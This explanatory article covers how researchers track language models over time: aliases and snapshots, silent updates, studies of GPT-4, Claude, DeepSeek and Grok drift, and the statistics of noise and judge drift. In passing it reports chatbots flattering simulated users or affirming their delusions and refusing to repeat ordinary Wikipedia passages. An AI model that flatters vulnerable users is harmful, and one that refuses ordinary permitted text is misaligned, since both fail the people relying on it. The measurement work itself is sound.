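# Studying Language Models Over Time: What Changes, What Persists, and Why It Is Hard to Trace

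## What does it mean to follow a language model over time?

A longitudinal study measures or observes the same thing repeatedly over time. Social scientists have long used such studies to follow people, such as pupils or workers, by asking them the same questions year after year and comparing their answers from each round, or wave. In the past few years, researchers have applied the method to large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to learn what changes in their behaviour and what persists. The method is harder to apply to models because, while a pupil who changes schools is still the same pupil, it is often unclear whether the model questioned in March is the one that answers in June.

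### From weights to a named service

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine those probabilities. To produce an answer, software around the model picks one token, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones. The same weights can therefore produce two different answers to the same prompt within a minute.

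Researchers have often lowered the temperature to reduce this variation, but some recent models do not allow this. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page states that customers who use that Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset.

Few people use a language model on its own. The provider usually puts a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before the user's text, and may add filters, web search or a memory of past conversations. People use the resulting system through an app or website, while programs send it requests and receive answers through an interface called an API. Each API request includes the name of the model it is for.

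Such a name can refer to a snapshot or be an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page says that the snapshot behind one alias, chat-latest, "will be regularly updated". The company replaced the snapshot in June, August and October 2026. Over that period, the alias's description also changed from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT to the latest model available to paying subscribers.

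A model's name alone does not show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers between the two. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the newer dateless names can switch to a different snapshot.

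### Four designs

The most direct way to follow a language model over time is to test one named service repeatedly, keeping the prompts and settings fixed while everything behind the name is free to change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes one such system, AI Watchman, which builds its prompts from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics and measures how often models refuse to answer. A shift in the results shows that people who use the service now get different responses, but it does not show which part of the service changed.

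To compare successive releases, a researcher keeps a fixed set of prompts, called a battery, and deliberately changes the snapshot it runs on. If the provider still serves every version, the comparison can take an afternoon, and the release dates alone determine the period it covers. This method works only while the old versions remain available. A new release also usually includes many changes, so a difference between two releases seldom has one obvious cause.

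A third group of researchers compares checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at various points in a single training run. The architecture, training data and starting conditions stay the same, and only the amount of training differs. This design has the tightest controls of any, but it covers only the period before the model is released, and it works only if the developer kept and shared the checkpoints.

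Finally, people can observe a model through sustained use. The same person keeps using the model, but the prompts vary with the work and the model may change without warning. This method is less controlled than formal testing, but it can reveal problems that tests miss. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become forgetful and less capable. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic acknowledged that neither its internal use nor its evaluations had at first reproduced the faults, and it credited users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the repair possible. It also said that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. Users' reports are also harder to compare over time because their own skill and expectations change over the months.

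### Three answers to "the same model"

Each of these designs depends on a view of what must stay the same for the study to have one subject. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers who draw conclusions about a model assume its past outputs are informative about whatever later has the same label. They call the failure of this assumption the versioning problem.

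By the strictest definition, a model stays the same only as long as its weights do. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the weights as part of the model but excludes the system prompt and any database the system searches, however much they shape the answers. Researchers can enforce this standard for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, by keeping a copy. For a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the provider's service, they have to take the provider's word that the weights haven't changed. Oddly, the standard also means that a tiny numerical adjustment to the weights makes a new model even if no user would notice it, while a rewritten system prompt does not, even if it alters every answer.

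In practice most outside studies of closed models fall back on the name, because the name is what they can hold fixed. The identifier deepseek-chat shows how little that can secure. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept this name in its API while it replaced the model behind it, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, count ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* dates them:

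| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |

Some of the changes between releases were large. The June 2024 release raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 55% to 71%, and the March 2025 release raised the score on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, from 39.6 to 59.4. A chart of deepseek-chat's mathematics scores over this period would appear to show one model improving quickly, although the scores came from different models. A study that tested deepseek-chat on the first of every month would have missed two of the ten models, V2.5-1210 and V3.1-Terminus, because each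 was replaced before the next test.

One model can also have several names. In September 2024 DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models, after which deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder both referred to the merged model. From August 2025 deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner were two modes of a single model, the first answering immediately and the second reasoning at length before answering. In April 2026 the company switched deepseek-chat to another model, V4-Flash, and announced that the name would stop working on 24 July.

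DeepSeek disclosed these changes, so they were not "silent updates," a term Abraham and Bucknall reserve for changes that materially affect what users get and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Anyone who kept the change log with their data could date every break, but they could not do so from the model name alone.

The broadest definition of "the same model" covers the whole system that users meet, including its system prompt, filters, search results and default settings. This definition suits questions about what the public receives. Taken literally, though, it means that almost no system persists, since one that searches the web has new material to draw on every day. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes that a system persists from one time to another if and only if it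 belongs to the same kind at both times and has the same trustworthiness profile, with the same levels. The profile is the list of properties that people rely on, such as accuracy, and the levels are how well the system does on each. On this view, if two hospitals install matching tools but maintain them differently, the tools can become different systems.

Under this rule, people can still disagree about which properties belong on the list. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a clinical triage system, which sorts patients by urgency. Its accuracy held steady after certification, but a review of patient charts found anomalies. The provider, which had sold licences to twelve institutions, insisted that the system was "the same". Many clinicians thought it was substantially different and wanted a full reassessment, which would be costly. The provider is right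 if accuracy is the only property that counts, but the clinicians evidently counted others as well.

Three events show how far the verdicts come apart:

| Event | Same weights? | Same name? | Same system for the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek puts V3 behind deepseek-chat (December 2024) | No | Yes | No |
| A researcher switches from deepseek-chat to deepseek-v4-flash in its non-thinking mode (May 2026) | Yes | No | Yes |
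| Anthropic adds an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 4.6 (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers should choose what to follow based on their question. To make a claim about what training did to a model, they need to hold the weights constant, but if the claim is about what voters read on their phones, they need to follow the whole system. A model's name is convenient for keeping records, but it supports either claim only if the provider guarantees which weights or system it refers to.

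### Where a deployed system changes

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers. At the model layer, the weights change, for instance through further training or through quantization, which stores them at lower precision to save computing power. DeepSeek made such a change on 31 July 2026, when it began serving a retrained V4-Flash under the same name, deepseek-v4-flash. It kept the architecture and size and redid only the later stage of training.

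The system layer includes the parts around the weights, such as system prompts, safety filters, search, and the routing that decides which model handles a request. Changes in this layer caused the Claude Code complaints. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the tool did before answering. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but when engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline.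 Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

At the surface layer, a model with the same name behaves differently depending on how a person reaches it. DeepSeek's July update applied only to the API, while the app and website kept the earlier version. A researcher who tested the API that week to learn what app users were getting would have tested the wrong model. Similarly, the faults in the Claude Code episode never affected Anthropic's API, so a test battery run there would not have detected them.

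A snapshot protects a study against changes at the model layer, but much less against changes at other layers. Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier stay fixed, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026, text from three existing models carries the company's watermark. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images. The model names did not change, and the company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. From outside, such a repair can look exactly like a new model. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. With a closed model, researchers cannot reliably tell whether behaviour comes from the language model or from the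 components around it.

### Why one audit falls short

Most outside scrutiny of language models consists of audits, in which researchers send controlled prompts and analyse the answers, generally at a single point in time. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that this is no longer enough because language models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized (DEEP). Metaxa, a computer scientist, and Engler, who directs a centre on media and technology, both work at the University of Pennsylvania. Their project, AI Watchman, sends its queries weekly.

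A language model's answers change because they vary at random, because the web content the model draws on changes, and because providers adjust models and system prompts, sometimes without notice. Random variation calls for repeating each prompt more often within a wave of data collection (Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work suggests fifteen to twenty-five times), and only the other two causes call for more waves.

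Models are embedded in larger software, so two services that advertise the same model can perform differently if their filters differ. A version small enough to run on a phone will usually be less capable than one in a data centre. Many services also personalize models by storing facts about each user and drawing on them in later conversations. Access differs between users too. When OpenAI began to roll out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, it left out free and logged-out users. Embedding and personalization are reasons to test across more products and kinds of user. They are also reasons to test repeatedly, because the surrounding software and the stored facts keep changing.

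The argument from ephemerality is the hardest to answer. A search engine's AI-generated answer disappears when the user closes the page, and the provider holds any chat history that survives. A scholar might want to know, a year after an election, what answers chatbots gave people who asked whether they could vote in their state's primary. If nobody asked the question and saved the answers at the time, nobody can recover them. A saved copy of the weights helps only in part, because a researcher can generate a new answer from the old model but without the search results, system prompt and filters that would have shaped the original. When a panel study of people misses a wave, an interviewer can later ask respondents what they did that year and get an imperfect reply. Researchers can't do this with a hosted model, so a study of the answers it gave voters before an election has to be running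 by then.

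## What have repeated tests of the same service found?

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, released that March, was getting worse. OpenAI denied that it had degraded the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured how GPT-4's behaviour had changed. Later studies of drift (a lasting change in a system's behaviour between waves, whatever its cause) still cite their paper.

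### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

At the time, OpenAI's API offered two snapshots each of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, dated March and June. Chen and colleagues sent all four the same prompts, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. They were comparing fixed versions available at the same time, but the comparison still mattered to anyone who used GPT-4 as a continuing service. OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months, after which developers had to move to newer ones.

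The revised version of the paper covers eight tasks. GPT-4's results on seven of them were:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime or composite? (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| How many "happy numbers" lie in this range? (500 ranges) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506) | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
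| Easy programming problems (50) | Code ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, a set of 467 visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5's scores often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4's. For example, its accuracy on prime and composite numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

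The first version of the paper covered only four tasks and found a much larger drop in accuracy on prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers in March and 2.4% in June. All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always replied "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always replied "composite" would have scored zero, though neither could tell the two kinds of number apart.

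Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the four snapshots on 500 composite numbers, which the earlier test had lacked. They found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 switched the other way. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only the usual guess had changed.

The revised paper adds 500 composites, which changes the figures to 84.0% for March and 51.1% for June. A program that always says "composite" scores 50% on an evenly split list, so the June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But always saying "prime" would also score 50%, so their account does not explain the March figure. The choice of composites probably does. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, of which more than half are even and about nineteen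 in twenty have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. In one published transcript, the March snapshot rejects 16,450 because it is even, a check that would not rule out any of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites.

The two teams also read the March transcripts differently. When asked whether 19,997 was prime, GPT-4 listed the primes up to the number's square root and stated that none divided it, but showed no division. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model was only pretending to check. Chen and colleagues inspected eight cases by hand, judged the logic mostly sound and found the right conclusion in seven. Elsewhere, though, they found the model stating that 4,323 is not divisible by 3 (it is 3 × 1,441).

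### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection distinguishes what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. They say a model gains its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and which developers do not repeat. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, shapes how the model behaves, and developers redo it regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected a model's capabilities to stay much the same after release while its behaviour varied, and they saw nothing in the first version of the paper that contradicted this.

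The programming task is the clearest example. The prompt asked for "the code only", but the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks that are useful on a web page and stop the code from running. When Chen and colleagues later removed everything except the code, GPT-4's success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June. The June snapshot wrote better programs, but most would have failed if a developer had fed its output straight into other software.

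The big falls in the mathematics scores also depended largely on an instruction to think step by step, which the June snapshot ignored. GPT-4's replies about prime numbers averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, enough for little more than "No". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, the gap on prime numbers shrank, with accuracy of 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. On happy numbers the drop disappeared, with 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.)

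This supports the view that behaviour changed, but it does not prove that the capability survived. Narayanan and Kapoor claimed only that they saw no evidence of a loss. In slides from October 2023, they added that bringing out the same capability now took slightly different prompts. To settle the question for prime numbers, someone would need to find a prompt that restored the June snapshot to its March accuracy.

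Several findings hold despite the objection. The change in behaviour was large, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that it could break products whose developers had tuned their prompts to the older snapshot. The opinion-poll result does not depend on any view of mathematical ability. GPT-3.5 answered almost every poll question in both months, but 27% of its answers changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains at most a small part of the change.

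On the medical questions, GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the June snapshot corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Similar overall scores can therefore hide many changes in individual answers.

### Changes that followed a new snapshot

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 forms, for instance with "I am a Democrat" in front, which made more than 12,000 prompts. The work cost $33,482 on top of free credits from OpenAI and Google.

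The researchers used aliases for OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic's API offered no aliases, so they used dated snapshots of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight of the 12 models had no internet access, and the researchers set the temperature for these to zero, so neither news nor deliberate random sampling should have changed their answers.

To compare answers written in free text, Cen and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer lay from the average of the model's answers to the same prompt over the whole period. Their measure was the cosine distance, which for two embeddings **u** and **v** is

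1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Random variation makes it fluctuate from day to day, while a new model should cause a sudden, lasting shift.

One abrupt change had an obvious cause. GPT-4o's answers shifted at the start of October, while the other models' did not. OpenAI had switched the GPT-4o alias from its May 2024 snapshot to its August snapshot between 2 and 3 October.

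*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) tracked four GPT models over the 18 months ending in December 2025. In each round of testing, the researchers used the same prompts and test set to ask for the band gap of a compound, which is the energy an electron needs before the material can conduct. They measured each model's root mean square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large misses. The largest deviation from a model's average error in any round was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a GPT model the researchers had fine-tuned, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

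Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% to OpenAI's change to the GPT-4o endpoint on 20 November 2024, when the error shifted within a day. They call the update undocumented, although they cite an OpenAI source for it. The other three figures are harder to interpret, because the most extreme of many readings will lie some distance from the average even if nothing has changed. The researchers list both random variation and changes by the provider as possible reasons for the fine-tuned model's 13%.

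New releases also account for part of the drift in political answers. In *Changing Tunes*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and were based on real changes in regulation. The models stayed mostly neutral but showed a small, measurable shift to the right, which was stronger for some topics and models. They also hedged more over time.

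The study followed the company's line of models over the 36 weeks rather than a single snapshot, which is reasonable for a study of what the public reads. The shifts often coincided with new versions, so the drift mainly reflects differences between successive products. It gives little reason to think that any single model moved to the right after its release.

### Changes nobody has explained

Cen and colleagues found two other abrupt changes that they could not match to any announced update. One came on 3 September 2024, when several Claude and GPT models shifted together but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. It was prominent in questions that asked for predictions and weak in questions about how elections work. Before that date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically said it was "not possible to accurately predict" the vote by gender. Afterwards it tended to apologise and say it could not predict the result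 "with any certainty". The meaning hardly changed, but similar small differences persisted across many questions.

Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, particularly as one of the affected models was a dated Claude snapshot. A cause on the researchers' side, such as the software that sent the questions, would explain the timing more easily. Cen and colleagues describe their survey as fixed and do not suggest this. However, they record that on 3 September they began using a different endpoint for another model in the study, from the search company Perplexity. That switch could not by itself have altered Claude's answers, but it means the set-up was not entirely the same before and after the step.

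The other unexplained step came on 24 September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions about the current campaign but not on questions about settled facts, even though the model was offline. When asked how people at different income levels would vote, it declined to predict on 24 September. The next day it declined again but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican.

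The study also shows how limiting answer length to save money can distort a record. The researchers stopped every answer after 128 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search looked remarkably steady, partly because many of its answers began by restating the question and reached the limit before adding anything else. The results for GPT-4o with web search changed abruptly in mid-October, around the time more of its answers began to break off early.

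AI Watchman asks models to repeat passages from Wikipedia, and it has recorded changes that seem more targeted. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports overall refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9% across models. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related passages rose substantially. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion, just as Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who distributes abortion drugs by post. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's refusal rate was back to its earlier level a week later.

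The task is only to repeat an encyclopaedia's text, so a rise in refusals cannot come from a change in what the user wants. Metaxa and Engler suggest that such episodes may reflect decisions inside the company, but say that the data cannot prove it. The abortion episode may also rest on only one or two waves, because the 2025 paper describes the queries as biweekly and the later article describes them as weekly. GPT-5 was about a month old at the time, which left little history for comparison. The dataset has 3,121 passages in 52 categories, or about 60 in each, so one extra refusal raises a typical category's rate by nearly two percentage points. The results are labelled GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, without the date that identifies a snapshot. A different snapshot, a stricter filter or chance could have produced the rise.

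In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change in the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. Their test uses 20-turn conversations in which another model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting user with signs of mania or an interest in conspiracies. A grader marks each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. It also rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

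The August 2025 results came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark by Sam Paech, who co-wrote the paper. On the 14 opening prompts used in both tests, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a margin they put at the same order of magnitude.

By comparison, ChatGPT-4o, tested through its own alias both times, gave roughly the same results in October as in August. A fault in the grader or the simulated user would probably have affected those results too, so the reversal most likely happened in the ChatGPT-5 service. The size of the reversal is less certain because the August comparison relied on GPT-5 as the grader. Human graders marked only the October conversations, giving ChatGPT-5 an average of 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour,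 a ratio of about 2.6 to one.

The most obvious explanation is a new snapshot behind the alias, but two tests cannot show when the change happened or whether it came in one step. Kirgis and colleagues' own results for ChatGPT-4o suggest that they go too far in concluding that safety testing is "practically for naught" because the product may differ the next day.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed on its website but not in its API. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement moves from accepted ideas about evolution to the unsupported claim that ethnic groups have genetic interests that migration harms. In the first wave, from 27 October to 3 November 2025, Grok 4's scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. In the second, from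 8 to 11 November, they clustered around a mean of 71.0. The mean through the API was 24.8 in both waves.

The API score stayed steady, so a change to Grok 4's weights is an unlikely explanation. In every wave, Grok also gave appropriate scores to two control statements, one well established and one long refuted, so it had not lost a general ability to judge scientific claims. The cause was therefore probably something in the web service. On 7 November Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the company published nothing official.

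The website may have started sending questions to a different model. It showed visitors only a product name and did not let them choose a fixed snapshot. Later in November, another model, Grok 4 Fast, averaged 70.0 through the API, almost exactly what the website had begun to return. Scarso and colleagues say they do not know how or why the change happened. They also treat their first two waves as exploratory, with fewer runs than the later ones.

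### Results that held steady

Scarso and colleagues present their study as evidence of instability, and for websites it is. Their API scores tell almost the opposite story. For seven models, they give exact means on the disputed statement for both late November 2025 and mid-February 2026:

| Model, through the API | November mean | February mean |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.0 | 70.0 |
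| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 54.0 | 55.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Grok 4 (0709) | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 15.0 |

None of these means moved by more than two points in almost three months. Over the same period, Grok 4.1 Fast's mean on the web fell from 71.7 to 5.5, as 13 of 15 runs returned only a zero. The table covers a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how the models behave in general. But it suggests that the weights behind these names stayed the same while the software around one of them changed.

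Before calling a result steady, a researcher needs to know the smallest change the test could have detected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that he found this figure in none of the studies of deployed models he reviewed, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, comes closer to providing it, because he ran every test twice in a row and measured how much a chatbot's answers vary between consecutive runs.

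From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces of Mistral, Gemini and Claude, with three Claude settings. Each day he asked for scores from −5 to +5 on the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents, and for separate ratings of 15 imagined reforms. He could choose a product name and an effort setting, but not the snapshot or system prompt behind them.

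On the presidential actions, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, and Vasilyev attributes most of that increase to his shuffling the order of the items each day. Lengthening the gap from one day to 25 days added only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral. After 25 days, Claude's and Gemini's answers had changed by 0.46 to 0.62 points in all, which is less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which two different companies' chatbots typically differed on the same day.

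Three changes in the services stood out from this otherwise stable record, although they left little or no trace in the interface. Mistral's answers shifted mid-month, when its chat interface changed, and stayed different until the end. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days in September it gave August 2026, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Vasilyev noticed the link only because he had also been asking the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff date every day.

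## How can a real change be told from noise?

Vasilyev could tell that three chatbot services had changed because he already knew how much their answers varied from one run to the next. Without that knowledge, a researcher cannot tell whether an apparent change is real or comes from the random choice of tokens, the hardware, the questions, their wording or the method of scoring. A researcher who knows how much variation each of these causes can work out how many answers a study needs.

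### Why identical requests get different answers

Random sampling is the most familiar source of variation. A model that refuses a request 70% of the time will refuse it on some days and not on others, even if the model has not changed. Asking each question several times per wave and averaging the results reduces this noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise. He imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question scores either 0 or 1. The variance that comes from the choice of questions then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and asking each question again doesn't reduce it. A temperature of zero can also hide drift. If a model's chance of refusing rises from 55% to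 95% between two waves, at temperature zero it will refuse every time in both.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by giving an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

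The cause is rounding combined with shared computing. To calculate the probability of each token, a model adds up long lists of numbers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

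A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the way its software divides up each sum depends partly on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the probabilities. This affects which token is picked only when two tokens are almost tied, but once one token differs, everything after it can differ too.

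Thinking Machines Lab found that the same batch gives the same result every time, so the variation does not come from processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, the cause many engineers had blamed. When its engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched. The rewritten software was slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

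Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can accept that tradeoff, but users of a hosted model don't have that option. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the log probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average. As a possible cause besides batching, they point out that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different chips.

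### Questions, wording and judges

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to a given set of questions from the noise in the choice of questions. Researchers who claim only that a model changed on 500 particular questions need to account for just the first kind, which they can do by asking those questions repeatedly. To claim that the model got worse at mathematics, they also need error bars that account for the chance that the change would have been different on another 500 questions.

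A prompt's wording or formatting can change a model's accuracy slightly or greatly. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. But he also cites a study in which formatting alone moved accuracy by 76 points. Keeping the wording fixed prevents it from creating false drift, but the result may still hold only for that wording, as it did when GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot stopped following the instruction to think step by step.

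Researchers usually score large amounts of free text with another language model, called a judge, which adds its own noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero without changing their versions. When the judges picked the better of two answers, the chance that two runs disagreed about a pair ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These reversals mostly cancelled out over hundreds of questions, and none of the ten models being judged switched between beating and losing to the comparison model overall.

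Estimates of how much judges matter depend on what is measured. Messing compared three judges that differ in strictness and found that the choice among them accounted for 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score. Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice, and attributes only 2% to 16% of the noise in his comparisons to the scorer. A study that keeps one judge throughout is closer to Kaplan's case, because a judge that is equally strict in both waves has little effect on the difference between them.

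### When the judge changes too

If the judge is itself a hosted model, its provider can update it between waves. The update may change how strictly it scores, so scores can shift even if the model under study has not changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system that used Mistral-Small 3.1 to score proposals and select the top 30%. After a switch to version 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selection changed.

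Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The answers and human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

Li tested this by replacing one Gemini judge with another, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a percentage scale, a rise of 0.07 would look like a seven-point improvement in the model. With 200 human-scored answers and one rescoring for every five new items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers and one rescoring for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

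Researchers can avoid much of the problem by saving every reply and having one judge score all the waves together at the end, or by using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy. But *PromptOps* (2026) warns that even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people as the material it scores changes. For example, a judge that people checked on last year's replies may misread a new model's style. Li's fixed set contains only old answers and would not reveal this, so people also need to score some recent ones.

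### Error bars for a difference

Suppose that a model refuses a share p₁ of n₁ requests in the first wave and p₂ of n₂ in the second. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

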